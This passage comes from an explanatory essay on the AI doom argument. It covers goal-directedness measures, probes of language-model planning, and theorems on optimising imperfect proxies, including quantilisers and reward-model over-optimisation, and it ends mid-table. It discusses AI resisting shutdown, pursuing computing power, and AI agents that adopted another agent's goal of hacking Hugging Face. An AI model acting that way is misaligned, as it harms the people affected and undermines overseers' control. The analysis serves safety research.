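Demski objects that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries out many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best it has found. Only the final output matters, so a bad attempt only wastes time. In *control*, a system such as a heat-seeking missile gets only one attempt, and each action it takes affects what it can do next.

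Control doesn't require search. A thermostat reacts to the temperature without searching. A plant, which Demski compares to a very complex thermostat, achieves complicated goals even though no part of it seems to represent a target. A chess program combines search and control, since it evaluates many moves but plays only one in the game. Demski thinks the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

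The same device can succeed at selection and fail at control. Suppose a navigation device compares 1,024 routes and picks the quickest one on its map, which is 10 bits of selection. If the map includes a bridge that has collapsed, the car stops at the river and the device has achieved nothing as a controller. One commenter on Demski's post pointed out that a search takes place within a system's model of the world, so it may fail to optimise anything outside the model if the model is wrong.

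A controller without a model can fail when the effects of its actions change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, a system would need a model of what causes what.

Demski thinks a strong controller that doesn't search could still be severely misaligned, but that it wouldn't plan to cooperate at first and then betray people once it was strong enough. He adds that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident about this. If he is right, the doom argument's claim that AI would resist shutdown is easier to support for a system that searches, because search could find ways to avoid shutdown that training never rewarded.

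### Scoring a mouse

Other researchers look only at behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formula.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at either the left or right end. The mouse knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who suspects the mouse wants the cheese assigns a utility of 1 to getting it and −1 to missing it.

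The first step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. The goal alone doesn't determine the answer, because the mouse might be more or less competent. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence and, for each one, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids building in any further assumptions about the mouse. For a single decision, the predicted probability of option d is

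π_β(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ_d′ e^(βU(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected utility of option d and the sum runs over all the options. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β rises the better option becomes more and more likely.

The next step is to find the β that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour. The formula gives a probability of 0.8 for going towards the cheese when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

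Finally, the observer compares this prediction with random guessing. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what the mouse did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 1 bit, with a negative β, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could add a minus sign to the score in such cases.

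Yudkowsky's measure gives different results. If the baseline is random movement, getting the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so the first mouse averages 0.8 bits and a random mouse averages 0.5. The new measure gives the random mouse 0, because its successes aren't evidence of a goal. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the new measure's score, because the best β halves.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can score its behaviour against many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this score and the score for the true goal on a simulated agent crossing a small windy grid beside a cliff. Both scores fell as they mixed more random moves into the agent's behaviour. They then enlarged the goal area and had the agent behave optimally each time. The score for the true goal fell, because more of the possible behaviours would have reached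 the larger area anyway. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

### Is the goal in the mouse or in the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse in an environment from which the cheese has been removed. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. They conclude that any system would count as directed towards any outcome it cannot influence.

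This problem affects the verbal statement of the idea but not the formula. If the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, the cheese hypothesis predicts random movement, which is no better than the baseline, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues proved this for every goal a system can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote but reply that all behaviours then tie for the highest possible score. The tie seems harmless, since a score of zero means the goal has no predictive value.

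Their objection about descriptions is harder to answer. Suppose a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and the mouse always goes left. The mouse scores zero if the observer records only whether it ends up in the black hole, but it can score 1 bit for the goal of entering from the left if the observer also records which side it enters from. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

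Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same movements, so an observer can't tell them apart. An experimenter could add other food, but there would always be further goals to separate. A second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other does next.

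In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies that the measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour against stated candidate objectives. A car's speed also depends on what people measure it against, but people who all measure it against the road get the same answer. This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that any one objective belongs to the system. Clark accepts that a high score shows only that behaviour approximates maximising some objective.

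Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as useful tools as long as people state the assumptions behind them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly uses the word "motivations" as part of a model that helps predict an AI's decisions, without claiming that anything inside the AI is structured like a motivation.

Prediction is enough for many purposes, but the doom argument depends on predictions about situations that nobody has observed. Different goals can fit the same observed behaviour and still lead to different predictions about those situations. Levine notes that observers can't recover both a system's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions.

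For example, suppose an AI doctor chooses between two treatments, one for each form of a disease. Experimenters vary the probability that a patient has the first form, and the AI switches to the first treatment when the probability passes 40 per cent. If the AI values all cures equally, it must believe that the first treatment works 1.5 times as often as the second, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1. But an AI that believes the treatments work equally well, and values curing the first form 1.5 times as much, would switch at the same point.

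This method becomes powerful if the experimenters know the system's goal. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that applies to almost all decision problems of a certain simple type. If a system chooses nearly optimally under every local change to its environment, experimenters who know its utility function can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. The theorem doesn't show whether or how the system stores such a model.

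Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can settle whether it is goal-directed when its behaviour doesn't, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. However, the networks didn't act in any environment, and the program was given only their weights. Other researchers study what happens inside a network while it is running.

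### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A behavioural test of goal-directedness can confuse lack of effort with lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved using its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

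In one task, a model was given three, four or five simulated blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, so averaging many measurements would give a good estimate. The experimenters also asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the larger task.

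Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 17, and its abilities would allow an average of 17.5. The model gains 2 centimetres over random out of a possible 2.5, so its score is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below the maximum, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

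Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The experimenters also left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's responses. Still, the design shows that researchers can separate effort from ability. This matters for the doom argument because a system that doesn't fully use its abilities is less dangerous than tests of those abilities alone would suggest.

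### Maps and plans inside a network

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internals. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the full layout of a grid as text and asked it to move one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

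The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 67 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to the accidental layout of particular grids.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In another test, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, and the model picked it up 67 per cent of the time. Its success rate was 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent on the same grids without a key.

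Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. One probe identified the contents of each square with about 70 per cent accuracy, using the model's activity from before the model began to reason. The probe located the goal and the model's own marker only roughly, but on average its best guesses were less than two squares out, even on the largest grids.

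On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some of the wrong moves must have matched the decoded map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

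Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves at once. After the model had reasoned, the probe identified the next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model had reasoned, the probe identified the next move only 42 per cent of the time, but longer plans were easier to read than they were afterwards. Before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

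So the network holds some information about later moves before it makes the first one. Internal search would produce this, but so would other processes. For example, a network that had learned to turn typical grids directly into typical paths might also hold several moves in advance, without comparing alternatives. To show internal search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, researchers would have to find options the network rejected and the scores that led it to reject them.

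Probes also can't show that the network uses the information they decode. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the marker was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the moves, so Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the decoded maps and plans cause the model's behaviour.

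Earlier experiments on other networks had found stronger evidence of cause and effect. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions. They also cite several studies in which language models selected a later output before producing the words leading up to it, and similar findings in other kinds of network, including some that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These results make it hard to claim that trained networks only react one step at a time. But they concern plans within a single text or puzzle, and a program can plan well in Sokoban without preferring any state of the world outside the puzzle.

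### Goals that last beyond the task

The doom argument requires planning and also an objective that concerns the state of the world and stays the same from one task to the next. In the block and grid experiments, the researchers supplied the goal in the prompt and could have supplied a different one in the next prompt. The experiments therefore show how well a model pursues a goal it is given, as a navigation device does with a destination.

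The useless key is a partial exception, since the prompt gave the model no reason to fetch it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training left it with a preference that competed with its instructions. But the model usually ignored the key when fetching it meant a detour, and such a weak attraction falls well short of a stable objective.

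Recent AI systems can pursue goals for much longer than earlier ones. According to Levine, the best systems in 2019 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person seconds, and by May 2026 this had risen to tasks that take about sixteen hours. Levine also describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The incident shows that AI systems can pursue a harmful goal in the real world without a person choosing it. But agents that take up a goal because another agent proposes it are easy to redirect, which is some evidence that they lack a fixed objective of their own.

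Researchers have begun to design tests of how stable a system's goals are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how firmly a system holds a goal when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to redirect it, and over many exchanges. A system at level 0 has no goal and only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2 it keeps to the goal within a single conversation or over a short period. Even a high rating could mean only that a system keeps to the goal its user gave it.

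The mouse formula could be used to test more directly for objectives that no user supplied. Suppose a model carries out 100 different tasks, each with two equally good methods, one of which leaves it with more computing power. If it chooses that method 50 times, in no particular pattern, the hypothesis that gaining computing power is one of its objectives does not help predict its choices. If it chooses that method 80 times, the hypothesis scores 0.28 bits per task, or about 28 bits in total. As with Yudkowsky's measure, the experimenters would have to state the hypothesis in advance.

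Even then, the model might be pursuing computing power for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect a distant goal only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate result as for pursuing the goal. To find out which one the model is pursuing, researchers would have to separate the two, for example by offering it computing power it could never use. They could also look for the objective inside the network and check whether changing it changes the model's choices.

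## Optimising an imperfect version of human values

Even if an AI system competently pursues a lasting objective, the doom argument needs the premise that an objective close to the human one would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky defended this premise in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits the details of human morality.

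Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing from human values. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. He expected most utility maximisers to do something like this, because they would explore only while exploring was likely to be worthwhile, then repeat the best option found. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not actual discoveries or friends, would settle for the feelings. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

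He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every one would be. He says that most of his reasons are in his earlier posts, so the essay states the claim more than it proves it.

*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them. Suppose an AI maximises U + W, where U is true human utility and W is a mistake. If U ranges from 0 to 100 and W from 0 to 1, the AI will never give up more than 1 unit of U to increase W, so people lose very little. On this view, the difficulty is specifying U. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that leaving something out of an objective needn't make it disappear. Nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a great deal of it.

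### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when leaving something people value out of an AI's objective is disastrous. Its model generalises Russell's remark about unconstrained variables. The model describes the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, more of one attribute means less of another. The AI's objective is a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

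If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level, for the same reason that the island machine covered all the shared farmland with panels. The model therefore excludes cases like carbon dioxide, where pursuing one thing produces another as a by-product.

The lowest possible level might still be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes human utility below any level u that someone cares to name:

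- For every u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result holds for every algorithm that keeps improving the proxy towards its highest possible value. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without this loss.

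An example with two attributes, a and b, shows what the conditions do. Both are measured from today's level, the resource limit is a + b ≤ 0, and the AI's proxy is a. If human utility is simply a + b, moving 5 units from b to a leaves utility unchanged. Compactness fails here because equally good states continue forever in both directions. If human utility is instead −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The same move then lowers utility from −2 to about −148, and larger moves lower it without limit. But if b can't fall by more than 1 unit, utility never drops below about −3.1.

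Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a service that recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

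Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The users end up worse off than at the start, but not catastrophically, because no attribute can fall below zero.

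How much harm an omission can do therefore depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. The number of living people can't fall below zero, but a fall to zero would be human extinction, which is enough for the doom argument.

The theorem assumes the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the AI keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. People can also keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. People who argue for AI doom dispute the last condition.

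Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that the answer causes problems for applying decision theory. People often replace what they value with something simpler, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth found a theorem about proxies insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of them. A proxy can respond to everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. For example, a government might add up health, income and education with equal weights, even if its citizens would weigh them differently.

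### A model of strong optimisation

Cross and colleagues study proxies that leave nothing out. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its values resemble human values, and then let it optimise the world. The function f gives the human value of each state of the world, and g gives the agent's. Before the agent acts, the states follow a baseline distribution p, which gives every state a positive probability. The agent's *optimising power* is a number k ≥ 0.

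An *optimiser* is any rule that turns k, g and p into a new distribution over states and meets four conditions:

- When k is zero, the distribution is still p.
- Raising k never lowers the expected value of g.
- As k grows without limit, the agent becomes certain to reach a state whose value to it exceeds M, for any M below the highest value g can approach.
- As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches that highest value.

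The last two conditions are equivalent if g is bounded. If g has no upper limit, an agent could raise its expected value by taking a gamble that would almost certainly produce a worthless outcome but had a tiny chance of producing an enormously valuable one. The third condition rules this out.

One rule that meets all four conditions is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which gives state x the probability

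p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ_y p(y)e^(kg(y)).

The rule multiplies each baseline probability by e^(kg(x)) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. It resembles the formula for the mouse's choices, with k in place of β.

A proxy g is *catastrophic* if expected human value falls to its minimum as k grows without limit. It is *partially catastrophic* at level η if expected human value ends up no higher than η. The fall has to happen for every baseline distribution and every optimiser.

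### The railway junction

The first version of the model has a finite number of states, |X|, each with a value between 0 and 1. The researchers guarantee that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. By Theorem 4.1, if people give no state the perfect value of 1 and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee if and only if β is at least 1/|X|.

To prove this, Cross and colleagues give the agent a copy of the human values with only the worst state changed, which the agent values at 1. The agent prefers that state to all others, so every optimiser ends up there. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no errors, so only f itself can pass.

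Perfect states provide some protection, because an agent that also rates one of them at 1 might settle there instead of in the worst state. A catastrophic proxy must therefore misrate every perfect state as well, so Theorem 4.2 raises the threshold for β to (the number of perfect states + 1)/|X|, as long as people assign at least three different values.

In the railway example, the agent is right about three of the four states but values the crash at 1 instead of 0. Suppose all four states are equally likely at first, and the agent is a Boltzmann optimiser. The results are:

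| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Expected value to the agent | Expected value to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The crash had a baseline probability of one in four, and the agent ranks it highest, so causing it scores only 2 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. An agent with the right values would also score 2 bits for sending both trains straight ahead, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes.

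Human value falls from the start here because one bad state in four is a large share. Suppose a larger railway has 100 settings. One causes a crash, and the other 99 are split equally among the three harmless values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The agent again makes one mistake, valuing the crash at 1. Expected human value is 0.66 at k = 0 and rises to about 0.81 at k = 10, because the agent mostly moves towards states that people also value. It then falls to 0.73 at k = 20 and 0.16 at k = 50. Someone who tested this agent only at low power would conclude that more power increases human value.

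Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are about a million, and one error is enough to make the proxy catastrophic. If researchers checked a thousand settings at random, they would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the error. Railway engineers would instead start with the settings that lead to crashes, which the model's test doesn't allow for. Starting there helps only with disasters that people can think of in advance.

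### A thin spike at the worst state

The second version of the model has infinitely many states, each described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions, f and g, are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states and guarantee that the probability of f and g differing by more than α is below β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test however small α and β are, as long as both are positive.

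To build such a proxy, Cross and colleagues start with f and trim its extremes so that it never gets very close to 0 or 1. The trimming is small enough to stay within α. They then pick a state that people value at 0 and add a narrow spike there that reaches 1. They also add a narrow dip to 0 somewhere else, so that g still covers the full range. They make the spike and the dip thin enough to keep the chance of sampling either one below β.

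The agent now prefers the tip of the spike to every other state. As k grows, every optimiser concentrates probability around the tip, and expected human value falls to 0.

The proof shows that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and saying they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need a prior over the proxies that training might produce.

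The theorem also describes what happens as optimisation power grows without limit. Finding a thinner spike takes more power, but not much more. Suppose the agent values one disastrous state at 1 and all other states at 0.95, and every state is equally likely at first. A Boltzmann optimiser reaches a 50 per cent chance of disaster when e^(0.05k) equals the number of other states. With a million other states this happens at k ≈ 276, and with a billion at k ≈ 414. Making the disaster a thousand times rarer therefore raises the power needed by only half. The model provides no way to measure k for a real AI system, so nobody can say whether 276 is a lot.

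### Bad trade-offs between good things

The third version of the model uses attributes again. The agent now cares about every attribute people care about and always wants more of each, but it may trade one for another at a different rate than people would. Cross and colleagues call its value function a *tradeoff proxy*.

The possible combinations of attributes form a bounded region. Its *Pareto frontier* consists of the points where raising any attribute requires lowering another. According to Theorem 6.1, a tradeoff proxy that is partially catastrophic at level η exists if and only if people value some point on the frontier at η or less.

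One direction of the proof is short. An agent that always wants more of everything never stops at a point where it could have more of one thing without having less of another, so it ends on the frontier. If human value is η or less where the agent ends, then at least one point on the frontier has a human value of η or less.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take a badly valued frontier point and build an agent that prefers it to every other feasible point. Because no other feasible point is at least as good in every attribute, they can draw a surface that touches the feasible region only at the chosen point. They then define an increasing value function that is constant on this surface and lower at every other feasible point.

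Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. It can serve fewer meals with better ingredients or more meals with cheaper ones. Let s be satisfaction and m the number of meals, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the budget allows any combination with s² + m² ≤ 1. The owners value 2s + m, while the agent values s + 2m.

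The owners' ideal is s ≈ 0.89 and m ≈ 0.45, which they value at about 2.24. Because its proxy has the weights the wrong way round, the agent chooses s ≈ 0.45 and m ≈ 0.89, which they value at about 1.79, or 20 per cent less. With a more extreme tradeoff proxy, the agent would give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible, which the owners value at 1. Fully optimising a tradeoff proxy can't produce a worse result, because 1 is the lowest human value on the frontier. An idle restaurant has a value of 0, but it isn't on the frontier.

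A total catastrophe, in which the agent chooses the worst state of all, requires an oddly shaped region of states. No other state in the region can be better than the chosen one in every respect, or worse in every respect. Cross and colleagues call such regions possible but "not terribly natural". A partial catastrophe requires only that the frontier include a bad state.

This version of the model also applies to two people who care about the same things but weigh them differently, since each person's values are a tradeoff proxy for the other's. Few people would expect a world optimised for a neighbour's values to be worthless, so the theorem alone can't show that an AI's trade-offs would be worse than a neighbour's. Whether they would be worse depends on how different the trade-offs are and on what the frontier includes.

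### Which kind of closeness protects people

In this dispute, values that are "close" to human values can be close everywhere, or very close almost everywhere but far off in a few places.

Optimising g is safe if g is close to f everywhere. Suppose g never differs from f by more than ε. The agent's favourite state scores at least as high on g as the best state for humans does, and each of these scores is within ε of the same state's score on f. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse for humans than the best state, however powerful the agent is. This is why the small mistake W in *On the fragility of values* does so little harm.

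*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a more exact bound. The loss from optimising a proxy depends on whether the proxy scores at least one good option fairly, and on the most it overrates any option. A proxy can therefore underrate nearly every good option without doing harm, as long as it scores one of them fairly. But if it greatly overrates even one bad option, a strong optimiser may choose that option. At the junction, the agent scores the best state correctly but overrates the crash by 1, so people lose 0.9.

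Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 rely on the second meaning of "close". Their tests limit how often the agent is wrong, or wrong by a large amount, but not the size of its worst error. A high average score on randomly chosen cases is therefore weak evidence that strong optimisation is safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that people need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures it will face in use.

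### How much information a safe objective needs

Cross and colleagues leave open whether catastrophic proxies are typical. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that they are, at least for very capable agents whose objectives concern outcomes. They treat human preferences and the environment as random, then ask how much information about those preferences a proxy must contain for the agent to do acceptably well on average.

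They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the performance of two robots. The first is untrained and knows nothing about the world, so it falls over and does little harm. The second is superintelligent and knows the world very well, but its objective was chosen at random, so it may rearrange the world into something worthless.

For the agent to reach V on average, the proxy must contain at least D/a bits of information about human preferences. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability r, where r is close to zero if random objectives reliably lead to worthless outcomes. Roughly, D reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these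 chances. Dividing by a is necessary because most safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

If V is 0.5 and r is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy then needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues think that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether a safe objective is feasible thus depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

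The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Learning that people dislike a flood wouldn't help the agent guess that they dislike a slightly deeper one. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the agent still can't infer anything about one group's value from another's.

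They argue that the information needed would remain enormous. Their argument also assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group instead contained a billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could almost certainly reach one of them, and the theorem would require only about 4 bits. An objective such as "keep people alive and free" covers a vast number of outcomes, so it matters a great deal which assumption is closer to the truth.

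### Limiting optimisation

If moderate optimisation of a proxy helps and extreme optimisation is destructive, developers could build systems that optimise only moderately. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer provides about human preferences, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without information. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the best uninformed policies be better than others in the real environment. Their limited agent chooses policies by the same exponential rule as the Boltzmann optimiser. But the theorem doesn't identify the right level of optimisation, and limiting an agent's capabilities also limits the good it can do.

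Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A maximiser takes the action it ranks highest. A quantiliser starts with a baseline distribution of actions, which might be based on what a careful person would do, and picks at random from the top-ranked fraction q of that distribution. Like the system that picked at random from its top-ranked outcomes, it can make any disaster at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline.

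In the railway with 100 settings, a maximiser always causes the crash. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks from the ten settings that the agent ranks highest, which are the crash and nine of the best settings for humans. The probability of a crash is 10 per cent and the expected human value is 0.81. With q = 0.34, the probability falls to about 3 per cent and the expected value rises to 0.87. But in the original junction, where the crash is one state in four, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 causes a crash half the time, and the expected human value is 0.45, which is worse than setting the switches at random.

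So a quantiliser is only as safe as its baseline, and the risk accumulates over repeated actions. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand independent actions is about 63 per cent.

The limit also applies to good outcomes. If a careful researcher would think of a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 would choose it at most once in a million. Developers who want results beyond human reach therefore have a reason to lower q or to build a maximiser instead. A quantiliser might also build a maximiser, if doing so ranked among its top actions and was common enough in the baseline.

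Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI during training. They write the proxy score as M = G + ξ, where G measures how well a model achieves what its developers really want and ξ is the error. The effect of strong selection for M depends on whether G or ξ has the *heavier tail*, meaning that it produces extreme values more often. Similarly, if an employer hires by test scores, the top scorers will be very able when ability varies widely and luck only a little, but mostly lucky when luck is occasionally enormous.

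Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which show that optimising the proxy remains useful when G has the heavier tail. As the tail of ξ gets heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected value of G falls without limit. Maier and colleagues argue that the error in a general-purpose system can grow in many directions that training doesn't constrain, so the harmful case is a plausible default. Since nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become harmful, they want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or to limit model size.

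The theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, as the paper acknowledges. Its claim about the default is an informal judgement, because nobody knows the distribution of ξ for a real AI system. Unless someone can locate the breaking point, developers also cannot tell whether a limit set under the proposal is below it, or so far below it that they are giving up large benefits for no gain in safety.

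Such a limit would apply to parameter fitting, but k in Cross and colleagues' model measures steering. A developer could stop training early and then give the finished AI more computing time, tools or copies of itself, any of which might increase its power over the world.

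## Over-optimisation measured in language models

Nobody can measure k for an AI system acting in the world, but researchers routinely measure how hard they have optimised a language model in training. Developers want to optimise answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, which take people time and money to judge. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes, developers usually train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the training objective. This score is a proxy for human judgement. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

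### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to optimise for a reward model's score is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. With n = 64, this method did better than reinforcement learning in WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts let the language model visit more websites.

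OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary answers, which act as the baseline distribution. To calculate it, give each answer a rank u, the fraction of ordinary answers that score no higher. If ties are rare, an ordinary answer's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers. For them ln u averages −1/n, so the result is

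ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Natural logarithms give a result in *nats*, each worth about 1.44 bits. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. Two other ways of counting give higher figures for the same process:

| Measure | Best of 16 |
|---|---|
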